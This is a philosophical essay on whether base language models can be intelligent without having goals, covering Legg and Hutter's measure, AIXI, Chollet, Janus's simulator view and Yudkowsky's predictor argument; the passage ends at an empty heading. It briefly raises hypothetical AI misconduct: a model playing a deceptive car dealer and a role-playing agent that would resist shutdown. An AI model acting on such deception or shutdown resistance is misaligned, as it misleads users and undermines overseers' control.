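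A defender could say that this is true of everyone, since the human in Legg and Hutter's example also needs a keyboard and some way to see the rewards. But a human who understands the game will usually try to win with any reasonable key layout, whereas a base model's guesses may depend on what sort of document the history resembles.

Legg and Veness (2011) later tried to make the measure usable in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generate environments by writing random programs in a language with eight symbols, plus an instruction for random outcomes. The agent's actions go onto the program's input tape. The program's first output symbol is the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and the second is the observation. Short programs come up more often, so the test needs no separate weights. The choice of language affects which agents do well. With one like Lisp,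 environments that are easy to describe using lists would be more common, so agents that handle lists well would do better.

In this test, Legg and Veness run each program twice, once as written and once with every reward multiplied by −1, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average. Any policy that ignores rewards must also score zero on average, because it behaves the same way in both runs and loses in one what it gains in the other. A system could therefore predict every observation perfectly and still score zero if nothing made it choose differently when the rewards changed.

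Prediction can itself be the task, with a text as the observation, a guess at the next token as the action, and a point for a correct guess as the reward. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* claims that every task requiring intelligence "can naturally be formulated" as maximising expected utility in a framework of agents. That may be right, but describing a task this way does not make whatever performs it an agent in any stronger sense than a pocket calculator is.

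### Intelligence without an objective

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) acknowledged that their definition might leave out an agent that has no objective but could be called intelligent "in an abstract sense". They said that its intelligence would have "no observable consequences". The 2007 version repeats this point and adds the case of an agent that has no desire to use its intelligence to affect its environment. In both cases, they say, the intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". The kind of intelligence that interests them requires an objective that the agent "actively pursues".

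In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) allow that intelligence may be partly "contemplative", but they cannot conceive of a way to measure it in an agent without goal-driven behaviour. In their view, only actions can be evaluated objectively.

Base models are a natural test of this reply because people can observe what these models can do, for example by measuring their log loss on new text or having them complete "The square root of 4 is". Developers also build commercial products on them. If a base model has no objective of its own, then a system without an objective can display its intelligence and be useful, and the reply is false as stated.

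The reply works if the "objective" can be one that somebody else supplies. Whoever measures log loss has decided that accurate probabilities are better than inaccurate ones, and without some such standard we couldn't say which of two base models is better. This weaker claim is plausible, and it is all the formula requires, but it is about measurement and gives no reason to think that the system being measured pursues anything. A defender might instead insist that base models do pursue the objective of accurate prediction. Base models would then not be a counterexample, but the defender would have to argue that training gives a network that objective.

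Legg and Hutter themselves discussed a way to observe intelligence without any pursuit of goals. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney had proposed text compression as a test of machine intelligence. A program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. In 2007, the best programs compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, while humans, who can use their knowledge of the world, managed about 1. Legg and Hutter agreed that a program that compressed dialogue extremely well could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation. They doubted whether a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI.

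They had a related complaint about a test by W. D. Smith, in which an agent answers a series of problems for points. The problems are passive, they wrote, and succeeding in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator". A base model in pre-training is a spectator because its outputs never affect the text that comes next. Their remark is a fair criticism of treating a low log loss as proof that a model could run a company. It does not count against the claim that base models are intelligent, since a spectator can be insightful and the critics of goal-based definitions think insight is a form of intelligence.

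### AIXI, the highest scorer

AIXI, an agent Hutter defined before the measure existed, has the highest possible universal intelligence. *The New AI* describes it as a combination of Solomonoff induction and an expectimax computation. Solomonoff induction makes predictions by considering every computable hypothesis and giving simpler ones more weight. For each available action, the expectimax computation considers every possible response and every action that could follow, then selects the available action with the highest expected total reward.

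A version of AIXI with only two hypotheses can play the Two Coins Game. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 that the coins are fair and 0.1 that both have heads on each side. Its probability for one head is then 0.45 and for two heads 0.325, so it guesses 1. If two heads come up, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the trick coins to about 0.31. The probability of two heads is now 0.48 and of one head 0.35, so it switches to guessing 2. The full AIXI does this with all computable environments at once. At the playground slide, it would also calculate the value of being at the top before deciding to climb.

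AIXI is an agent in all four senses. It has the role of an agent, and its design lets people predict it by supposing that it seeks reward. It chooses actions because of the consequences it represents, and it pursues reward in every environment for as long as it runs. Someone who suspects that the definition presumes agency can therefore point out that its perfect intelligence is as much an agent as anything could be.

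Nobody can build AIXI, because its calculation is incomputable. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. AIXI's behaviour also depends on its starting weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI starts out almost certain that it will never get any reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy, such as outputting the digits of √e. From the outside, AIXI would then look just like a simple program that outputs those digits, although AIXI would be comparing consequences at every step.

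*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-authored, considers how AIXI relates to language models. It says that AIXI, as a learning algorithm, should be compared with a language model's architecture and training algorithm, and that a trained model should be compared only with an AIXI that has received the same training data. It suggests that pre-training on internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictive part. The AIXI recipe for a general agent would add explicit planning and decision-making to the predictor. The paper treats it as an open question how far today's harnesses do this, or how far models learn it implicitly from reinforcement learning.

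Genewein and colleagues use "agent" in a stricter sense than it had in 2007. By the earlier standard, a bare predictor became an agent once someone decided how to interpret its outputs. They treat the predictor as one component of an agent, which is close to what the critics say about base models.

### Whether achieving a goal requires having one

If agency is a role, premise 2 of the objection, that only an agent with goals can achieve them, is trivially true because every π in the formula is an agent. Premise 3, that next-token predictors have no goals, is then false because a base model can also fill that role.

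If agency is a matter of interpretation, premise 2 holds fairly well for high scorers, which have to change their behaviour when the rewards change. It can fail for low scorers. The program that always outputs "climb" achieves the goal at the slide, but saying that it wants to slide tells us nothing more than saying that it always climbs. A language model that scored well would be an agent in this sense only together with its text format and decision rule, while premise 3 is about the network alone.

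If agency is a mechanism, Legg and Hutter reject premise 2 themselves. The philosopher Ned Block had argued that a machine that passed the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter answer that they "simply do not care" whether an agent works by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. If it succeeds in a wide range of environments, it has the ability they set out to define. Many readers will find this too generous. But a definition that counts a look-up table as highly intelligent requires too little of what goes on inside a system, which is the opposite of the fault that the objection alleges.

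Persistent goals can even lower the score. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it is very good at making them. In an environment that rewards something else, it has no reason to collect the reward unless that leads to more paperclips. The formula would give this machine a low score, and a much higher one to a system that pursued whatever each environment rewarded and dropped that goal afterwards.

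Premises 2 and 3 are therefore hard to hold together. Achieving goals implies agency only in a weak sense, and base models may well have agency in that sense. They may well lack it in a more demanding sense, but achieving goals does not require that kind of agency. The objection seems strong because "having goals" can be read in the weak sense in one premise and the demanding sense in the other.

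AIXI does not support premise 2, because the formula scores a policy only on its outputs, and an infinite table with the same outputs would score the same as AIXI. It does suggest a more modest argument, because large tables are impossible in practice. In the Two Coins Game, the numbers of heads over 20 rounds can form 3^20 sequences, about 3.5 billion, and a table would need an entry for each. A program that keeps a running count of heads needs only two numbers. Any machine of realistic size that did well in a wide range of environments would have to replace the table with something compact, and a model of what its actions lead to is an obvious candidate. This would connect high intelligence with agency as mechanism, much as Soares connects long-horizon ability with wanting. But the connection would depend on which machines can be built and what training produces, and neither is part of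 the definition.

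## Definitions of intelligence that mention no agent

Legg and Hutter's formula needs a reward in every environment, but several rival definitions of intelligence don't need one at all. Anyone who accepts one of these rival definitions can hold premise 4 of the objection, that some next-token predictors are intelligent, without deciding whether those predictors have goals. But every test of intelligence sets a task and a standard of success, so testing tends to reintroduce a goal, though often only the tester's. For example, an office that buys a spelling checker wants correct spelling, but the checker can be excellent without having any goals.

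### Prediction and compression

On one account, intelligence is the ability to predict many kinds of data well. The ideal predictor is Solomonoff induction, which also supplies the predictions in AIXI. It weights every program whose output begins with the data so far by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. The probability of a continuation is the share of the total weight held by programs that produce it.

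Legg and Hutter illustrate the preference for simple explanations with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k gives 10 as the fifth number. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers just as well but gives 58 as the fifth. Suppose the first rule takes 10 bits to write as a program and the second takes 30. If these were the only two programs, Solomonoff induction would favour 10 over 58 by 2^20, or about a million, to one. The full method is incomputable, so real predictors can only approximate it.

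Good prediction and good compression are the same ability. Suppose that one of four words always comes next, with these frequencies:

| Next word | Frequency | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| the | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| your | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| that | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The average cost is 1.75 bits per word, while a code that ignored the frequencies would need 2. In general, the best code spends −log₂ p bits on a word with probability p. A predictor that had the frequencies back to front, expecting "that" half the time and "all" one time in eight, would give the common words long codes and average 2.625 bits. The equivalence also runs the other way, because a code that spends ℓ bits on a word in effect gives it a probability of 2^(−ℓ). With logarithms to base 2, the log loss of a base model is therefore the number of bits it would need to store the text. (A fair contest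 also counts the size of the program, or an entrant could hide the text inside it.)

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo built an intelligence test, the C-Test, on related ideas. Test-takers give the next or missing letter in a sequence, as in many IQ tests, but each question has a calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12, because it alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. The complexity measure includes a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it computable. In each question, one explanation is much simpler than the rest. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, called the C-Test the only formal definition of intelligence that had so far produced a usable test.

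They regard their own measure as extending the C-Test from passive environments, which ignore what the system does, to active ones:

| Environment | Ideal system | Measure for other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Solomonoff induction | C-Test |
| Active | AIXI | Universal intelligence |

Legg and Hutter call both ideal systems agents, although all Solomonoff induction does is predict, so "agent" here can only mean a role.

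Legg and Hutter criticise the C-Test for including only passive tasks, the same criticism they made of Smith's test. Someone who equates intelligence with prediction can reply that success in the real world requires something in addition to intelligence.

The C-Test still sets a goal, which is to match the answer key. Someone who continued 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 could give a rule that fits, but would lose the mark because the tester prefers simple rules. Low log loss is also a standard that people chose, and a system can meet either standard without pursuing it.

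### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats skill as a product of intelligence. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get similar amounts of practice at tasks that nobody specified in advance, the more intelligent system is the one that ends up with more skill.

Chollet's formal version separates the learner from what it produces. A task generates situations, scores the responses and returns feedback. During training, the intelligent system writes a "skill program" to respond to the situations, and uses the feedback to write better ones. During evaluation, the last skill program responds to new situations without the intelligent system, and skill is defined as the program's average score.

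A system earns more credit when the evaluation demands something that training did not. Chollet defines a task's generalisation difficulty as

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

where S is the shortest program that does well enough in the evaluation, T is the shortest program that would have been perfect in training, H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given T. If S is 100 bits long and a 20-bit program can turn T into S, the difficulty is 0.2. If T already does well enough, the difficulty is zero.

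Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency in a definition of intelligence. They say a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. Their objection is about computing resources, while Chollet's efficiency concerns prior knowledge and experience. Legg and Hutter's own measure also rewards fast learning. A better objection is that people call experts intelligent partly for what they already know. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet does not claim to have found the one true definition.

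Chollet's account explicitly includes goals. Each task includes a scoring function, and the evaluator decides how much each task is worth. An evaluator interested in human-like intelligence, for example, could give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human life. Chollet also assumes that the system has the "goal" of writing good skill programs, but adds, "We do not attempt to model why". This assumption does not affect the measurement, because a system that wrote equally good programs for no reason would get the same score.

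### Profiles of abilities

Psychologists often describe intelligence as a set of abilities. Legg and Hutter quote a statement signed by 52 experts that calls intelligence a very general mental capability involving, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated "general intelligence" without referring to the psychologists' work.

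Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do use that work. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which rests on more than a century of statistical analysis of human test scores. Each ability counts for 10%:

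- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories.

The ten abilities do not include wanting something. Planning, which is part of reasoning, means devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, but an examiner can supply the goal. One memory task is to keep applying particular rules or preferences over time without a reminder, but these preferences can also come from a user.

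Legg and Hutter would object to defining intelligence by a list of abilities. In their view, reasoning and planning matter because they help us achieve goals, and intelligence is the effect of such capacities, whatever they are. They also warn that a machine could get a respectable IQ score using a collection of special-purpose programs for IQ questions and be nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring checks for memorisation and robustness in some of their tests. But their choice of abilities still follows human psychology, and a very different kind of mind might solve the same problems with other abilities.

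### The forklift and its driver

Boaz Barak separates intelligence from agency altogether. He compares a base model to a forklift, which supplies the strength while a driver decides what to lift. The model supplies intelligence, and prompts and post-training direct it. Barak proposes measuring that intelligence by the computation used to train the model, but only for comparing models that share an architecture and are trained with the best current practices.

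By Barak's 2023 count, pre-training made a trillion or more adjustments to a model's weights, and later training made fewer than a million. On those figures, more than 99.9% of the model's intelligence would come from a stage that, in Barak's view, gives it no goals. Post-training has become more important since then, but the distinction between intelligence and direction does not depend on the figures.

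A deeper problem is that the proposed measure counts the computation that goes into a model. A developer could use the same computation to train a network to predict random digits, and the network would be useless. Barak's condition about best practices rules this out, but a practice is best only by some standard, such as low loss on varied text, and that standard is the developer's goal.

Some critics reply that training a network to succeed at many difficult tasks tends to produce both knowledge of the world and agency. This may be true of many training methods, but knowledge and agency can still be different things.

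### Intelligence as staying alive

Other accounts include agency on purpose. Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) ties intelligence to influencing one's own future. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) argues that any meaningful concept of intelligence must be biological, and that in biology intelligence is the ability to survive. In Bruiger's account, an organism continually produces and maintains itself, and things matter to it because it depends on its environment, while a tool has only the intelligence of whoever designed it or uses it.

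Bruiger also distinguishes the tester's goal from the system's. Testing an animal is like giving it a game. The tester presumes the object is to win, but the animal may be fitting the game into its own goals. On this view, a test score can fail to measure the animal's own intelligence.

Under this definition, every living thing counts as intelligent, which Bruiger accepts. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. The claim about tools is also hard to apply to Deep Blue, because attributing its intelligence to its designers doesn't explain how it played chess far better than they did.

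### Whether base models are intelligent

The objection to goal-based definitions is at its cleanest when premise 4 is about base models. The five accounts do not agree about them:

| Account | Is a base model intelligent? |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Yes, to the extent that it predicts many kinds of data well |
| Efficiency at learning skills | Contested |
| Profile of abilities | Partly, if suitable prompts bring out the abilities |
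| Barak's forklift | Yes |
| Staying alive | No |

The second row is contested because Chollet distinguishes a learner from what it produces. In one of his examples, an algorithm that trains networks to play games is the intelligent system, and a finished network is a skill program. By analogy, pre-training would be intelligent and the frozen base model would be its product. But if a prompt contains a few solved examples of an unfamiliar puzzle, the model may solve new ones. If those examples count as training, the model is also a learner.

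Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-5, which had both been through post-training, so their scores are only indirect evidence for premise 4. Still, a base model that can complete sentences about arithmetic and literary history has some of the abilities on their list. Premise 4 is reasonable unless one holds that only a living thing, or something like one, can be intelligent.

Accepting premise 4 weakens goal-based definitions less than critics suppose. Accounts based on prediction and abilities still need a standard of success, which the tester supplies, just as in Legg and Hutter's formula. Their formula also gives credit for turning knowledge into effective action, so two equally good predictors could get different scores in the Two Coins Game.

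### From achieving goals to predicting, and back

There is also a mathematical link between prediction and achieving goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any system competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and its rules never change. The agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.
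- A goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions, immediately, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences and can offer alternatives. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- The agent always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

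A world model here means an estimate of p, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to extract this estimate from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.75, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.065. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth up to 1,001 would reveal p about as accurately.

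The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with a probability we don't know. We give a robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can raise a red flag and then have the door open at most r times in 20 presses, or raise a blue flag and have it open more than r times. If the true probability is 0.75, an optimal robot raises the blue flag for every r up to 14 and the red flag from 15 onwards, because 15 is the median number of openings. We can therefore infer the probability of 0.75 from the switch at 15 out of 20, without looking inside the robot.

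Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the third assumption. The extracted model still had a low average error, which fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below 1/2, and to environments the agent cannot fully see. In such environments, an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The goals in this proof have no time limit, so moving at random is good enough after the first choice. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

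The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs no world model, since it can know which action is best without knowing how likely that action is to work. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem too. So the result connects competence with prediction, but it doesn't establish that agency is the mechanism that produces the competence.

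A perfect predictor need not achieve any goal. Solomonoff induction, for example, would simply keep producing probabilities as long as data arrived. To act competently, a predictor also needs a goal that ranks the possible outcomes, a procedure that uses its predictions to choose actions, and a way to carry out those actions. Its predictions must also cover what would happen after actions that nobody has yet taken. Richens and colleagues describe planning as deriving a policy from a world model and a goal. The same world model can serve any well-defined goal, so knowing that a system has a world model is not enough to infer which goal it has, if any.

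For a language model, the additions can be small. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a policy can be viewed as a model that predicts actions from the history and the task. A user can state a task in the prompt, and a harness can carry out the actions the model predicts. The goal then comes from the user, and much of the planning may come from the people whose actions the model learned to predict. But a likely action need not be a good one, as in the earlier example of the two doors.

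## The view of language models as simulators

When a prompt gives a character a goal, a base model can write what the character does next, whatever the goal is. In September 2022, the pseudonymous researcher Janus published *Simulators*, an essay that builds a general account of language models on this ability. In Janus's terms, the trained model is a simulator, and each character or process that appears in the text it generates is a simulacrum. Janus thinks people get confused about whether "GPT" is an agent because the name can refer to either one. (The essay's main example is GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI released in 2020.)

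### The rule and what it generates

Janus compares a base model to the laws of physics. The same laws apply to a rock, a mouse and a cat chasing the mouse. The cat has a goal even though the laws that govern it have none. A base model is likewise a rule for how any text continues. The text so far is the state of a small world, and each new token advances that world by one step.

Janus thinks people are mistaken when they judge what a language model knows from one prompt, as if a student's wrong exam answer showed that the laws of physics had not mastered the course. The essay quotes a user who told GPT-3 to simulate a very smart version of itself and immediately got the correct answer.

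Others had noticed the same thing when GPT-3 came out. In *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent and seemed to have no goals or preferences "beyond completing text". He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that can drive them, and suggested that perhaps we should assess those agents for agency. Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave an example in which GPT-3 continues as the speaker introduced in the prompt, praising science if the speaker is Sarah, who likes science, and criticizing it if the speaker is Bob, who thinks science is nonsense.

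Janus acknowledges that the comparison with physics is imperfect. A page of text leaves out most of what led its author to the next word, so a model has to infer the author's situation from the page. Another difference matters more for premise 3, the claim that next-token predictors have no goals. Nobody trained the laws of physics, but training produced the network and could have built something into it besides the intended rule.

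### Agents, oracles, genies and tools

Before language models became capable, writers on AI risk often sorted possible advanced AIs into a few types, which Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made familiar. Janus argues that a base model fits none of them:

| Type | What training optimises it for | Why a base model does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Achieving an objective | It will write for characters with incompatible objectives |
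| Oracle | Giving true answers | Log loss rewards realistic text, including lies, mistakes and fiction |
| Genie | Carrying out commands | It may continue a command with more text instead of obeying it |
| Tool | Performing one specific task | Its training did not single out any of the tasks people use it for |

The right prompt can make a base model act as any of the four, so one could object that it fits them all. For example, a list of correctly answered questions makes further correct answers likely. Janus agrees that a base model can play these parts, but argues that mistaking one of them for the model's nature leads to bad predictions. Researchers who treated GPT-3 as an oracle underestimated it because they took its answers to one prompt as the best it could do. Changing only the order of the examples in a prompt raised its accuracy on some tests by up to 30%.

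The first row of the table matters most for the dispute about agency. Janus argues that theorists had tacitly assumed that the trained policy was the same thing as the effective agent, meaning whatever pursues goals in the system's behaviour. The assumption is natural in reinforcement learning, where the policy trained to win at Go is also the Go player. In a base model, the policy is distinct from the agents it simulates. Several agents can share a scene, and all of them can disappear when the scene changes. Lower loss makes the model better at predicting what a clumsy burglar would do, without making the simulated burglar more skilled.

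Distinguishing the policy from the simulacra it produces helps predict a model's behavior. If the policy itself has a goal, that goal should survive a change of prompt, while a simulacrum's goal usually will not. When the concern is the harm that simulated agents could do, it is fair to argue that only actions matter, and that a system which writes an agent's actions is in practice an agent.

### Any goal, at any level of skill

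Janus also proposes the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to a limit set by the model's power. A strong model can write the moves of a bad chess player as well as those of a grandmaster, which are beyond a weak model.

The thesis combines the assumption that agents are in principle predictable with the original orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If agents with every mixture of skill and goals are possible, and a good enough predictor can predict any of them, then it can also generate their behaviour. Getting better at prediction doesn't narrow the range of things a model can predict, which still includes foolish people and the weather.

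The upper limit is disputed. A prompt can describe a genius who has cured Alzheimer's disease, but a base model asked for the genius's notes may just produce what people tend to write about cures for Alzheimer's. Janus advises having the model predict step-by-step work towards the truth instead of a finished article that announces an answer.

Janus also claimed that a predictor can generate better behaviour than any it learned from. Janus cited the Decision Transformer, a model that predicts which actions would lead to a requested score, and said it had matched the best results after training on random behaviour. A commenter who had run such experiments disagreed. On simulated movement tasks, the Decision Transformer trained on random behaviour achieved only 4% of what it could with expert data. The thesis includes an upper limit, so this result does not refute it, but it shows how much that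 limit can depend on the training data.

### Why a utility function describes text badly

Janus accepts that a utility function can describe anything in a trivial way. The essay gives four reasons why such a function would still be a poor summary of the text that base models learn from:

- People in the text rarely take the best action for their goals. They are forgetful, fickle and bound by habit.
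- Different passages record people with incompatible goals.
- Many tokens are not part of anyone's pursuit of a goal. To predict the year in a timestamp, a model needs to know about the world, not about what someone wants.
- When the next token is uncertain, log loss rewards spreading probability over several tokens, but a utility maximiser is not supposed to act more randomly because it is uncertain.

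The first two reasons are weaker than they look, because the agent hypotheses in Orseau and colleagues' grid experiments already allowed for errors and changes of goal. One could therefore summarise the text as the work of many fallible agents, but that would describe the writers without giving the model that learned from them a goal of its own.

The fourth reason depends on what counts as the model's action. If the action is a token, the model acts randomly. But the network outputs a list of probabilities, and log loss is lowest when these match the real frequencies. If the next word is "yes" 70% of the time, a utility maximiser that cared only about its log loss would deterministically give "yes" a probability of 0.7.

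So the four reasons count against a base model having any single goal about what the text should say, but not against it having the goal of predicting the text accurately. Predicting the year in a timestamp is as much a part of that task as predicting any other text. Janus sets this goal aside as a tautology, but it is the main candidate for a goal that a base model might have.

### Haggling over a boat

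Suppose a base model is continuing a story in which Ana wants to sell a boat for as much as she can get, and Ben wants to pay as little as possible. Ana has asked for $9,000, and Ben has offered $6,000. The model will probably predict a price not far below $9,000 if the next line begins with Ana's name, and one not far above $6,000 if it begins with Ben's, even though its weights are the same in both cases. Adding an earlier sentence in which Ben finds a crack in the hull lowers his likely offers.

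Training does not push the model to favour Ana or Ben. Suppose half of such stories end with a price that suits the seller and half with one that suits the buyer. A model that gives each ending a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 at that point. A model that gives Ana's preferred ending a probability of 0.8 and Ben's 0.2 has an average loss of 0.92.

Real base models write moves for both sides of a game. One reader of *Simulators* gave GPT-3 the first two moves of a chess game, and the model continued it for both White and Black. The game is playable until Black's thirteenth move, which puts the queen on a square occupied by Black's own bishop.

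The four senses of agency apply differently to the characters and the model. Ana and Ben have agency as a role if someone scores the deal each of them gets, and the model has it because log loss scores its predictions. Both characters clearly have agency as interpretation, since assuming that Ana wants a high price, for example, predicts her lines well. A goal about the price doesn't predict the model's output, because the model writes Ben's lines too. Whether to ascribe the goal of accuracy to the model remains contested.

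To test for agency as mechanism, we could add a sentence saying that a court has already fixed the price and that both characters know it. Ana would probably stop haggling, as a person would if they were haggling only to get more money. Within the story, then, she responds as an agent should. But the network could produce the same lines just by continuing a familiar kind of story, so the test does not show whether the network itself has agency as mechanism.

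Neither character's goal persists by itself, because a new prompt starts a new story. The writer Gwern has argued that consistency is easier than this suggests. A famous name can establish who is speaking within about four tokens, and a saved record of plans would let each run continue from the last. Different characters would also often make the same choices in the same position. Anyone who woke up as the head of a company would probably deal with whatever problem an employee had just brought in. With a saved record, a goal can persist for as long as the text does, but the text then carries the goal from one run to the next, much like the user's instruction to a coding agent.

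The scene may contain a third agent. If the story is a comedy, the best way to predict what happens next may be to consider what an author would find funny, even if the result frustrates both Ana and Ben. Janus calls this agent a virtual author, whose intentions differ from the characters'. The virtual author is also a simulacrum, since a different prompt would produce a different one.

### Role play and the role-player

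*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied these ideas to chatbots. Janus has described the paper as presenting the same framework again, so it is not independent support. A developer can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by placing a hidden introduction before the user's words. The introduction describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the model then continues the dialogue as such a character would.

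Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, not an actor who has studied a part. At any point, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with twenty questions. A chatbot with nowhere to write down a secret object has none until it names one, as in Shkolnikov's game with the secret number. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

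The role-play view also suggests ways to distinguish kinds of falsehood. Suppose a base model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it claims that France are the champions. Regenerated answers should vary widely if the model is making things up, but stay the same if it is playing an honest person with outdated information. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation, but will have to tell different lies to different people. For example, a model playing a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age, so a tester can expose the deception by playing both buyers.

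Shanahan and colleagues conclude from this picture that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and no agency, "not even in a degraded sense". They write that there is no true voice behind the characters because it is "role-play all the way down".

Their examples do not prove this. The game of twenty questions shows that the chatbot had no secret object, but a human improviser who cared only about staying consistent could play the same way. Askell's example of Sarah and Bob shows that GPT-3 has no fixed character across prompts, but a good actor who wanted very much to act well might also show none.

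According to Janus, Gwern once remarked that long-time users of GPT come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing a great many roles. Janus replies that one could equally describe physics as an agent that cares only about applying the laws of physics. Assuming that there is an agent playing the roles adds a hypothesis that suggests dubious predictions. An agent that valued playing roles well should want to get better at it, resist being shut down, and perhaps steer towards text that is easy to predict, but base models' training does not reward any of this.

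Janus's reply works against a role-player with long-term plans, but not against one that cares only about the next token, because such an agent would have no reason to prepare for later ones. This short-sighted role-player would behave exactly as a simulator does, so no observation of its behaviour could tell the two apart. The idea of such a role-player adds nothing to the simulator view as an interpretation, but it could still be true or false as a claim about mechanism. Finding out would require examining the network's internal workings.

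After talking with Gwern, Janus came to think that Gwern's view was subtler, and closer to treating physics itself as an agent that minimises free energy, an idea from theories of self-organising systems. Janus takes this to suggest that, to predict the world well, models may have to learn some of the optimising processes that agents use. If so, the simulator may differ less from the agents it simulates than the comparison with physics implies.

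### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting people is harder than being one of them. For example, whoever wrote the line "8633 = 89 × 97" could have picked the two primes and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8633 before it can confidently predict "89". Yudkowsky accepts that GPTs will fail at this when the primes are large. The model also has to predict experimental results that scientists only copy into their papers, and the particular mistakes that people make without trying. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can accurately play an error-prone person without being as error-prone herself.

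Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, and that they are neither imitators nor simulators. Commenters on the post objected that its argument is about the training task, while its title is about the trained network. They also disputed the claim that the task is harder than being a human. A task's difficulty depends on how well one has to do it, and nobody predicts text perfectly. People also face prediction tasks that they perform imperfectly. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander says that humans predict the next piece of sensory data on the same level that AIs predict the next token. One claim in Yudkowsky's argument survives these objections, which is that training on text keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. He confirmed that he had meant this.

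His examples do count against one version of the simulator view, in which the network predicts a writer's words by running a copy of the writer's mind. The line about 8633 is a counterexample, because simulating the writer's thoughts would not factor the number. A critical reviewer of *Simulators* made the same point about hard geography questions, which a network probably answers by working on the question itself. The reviewer added that even human actors do much of their thinking out of character, such as when they study the period a film is set in.

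Defenders of the essay reply that it makes no such claim about the network's internal workings. In their reading, the simulation is the growing text, and the network is the rule that extends it one token at a time. This reading leaves open how the network calculates each token. The reply answers Yudkowsky. But if the simulator view doesn't describe how the network works, it can't rule out that the network selects its outputs for their consequences.

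### What the network learned

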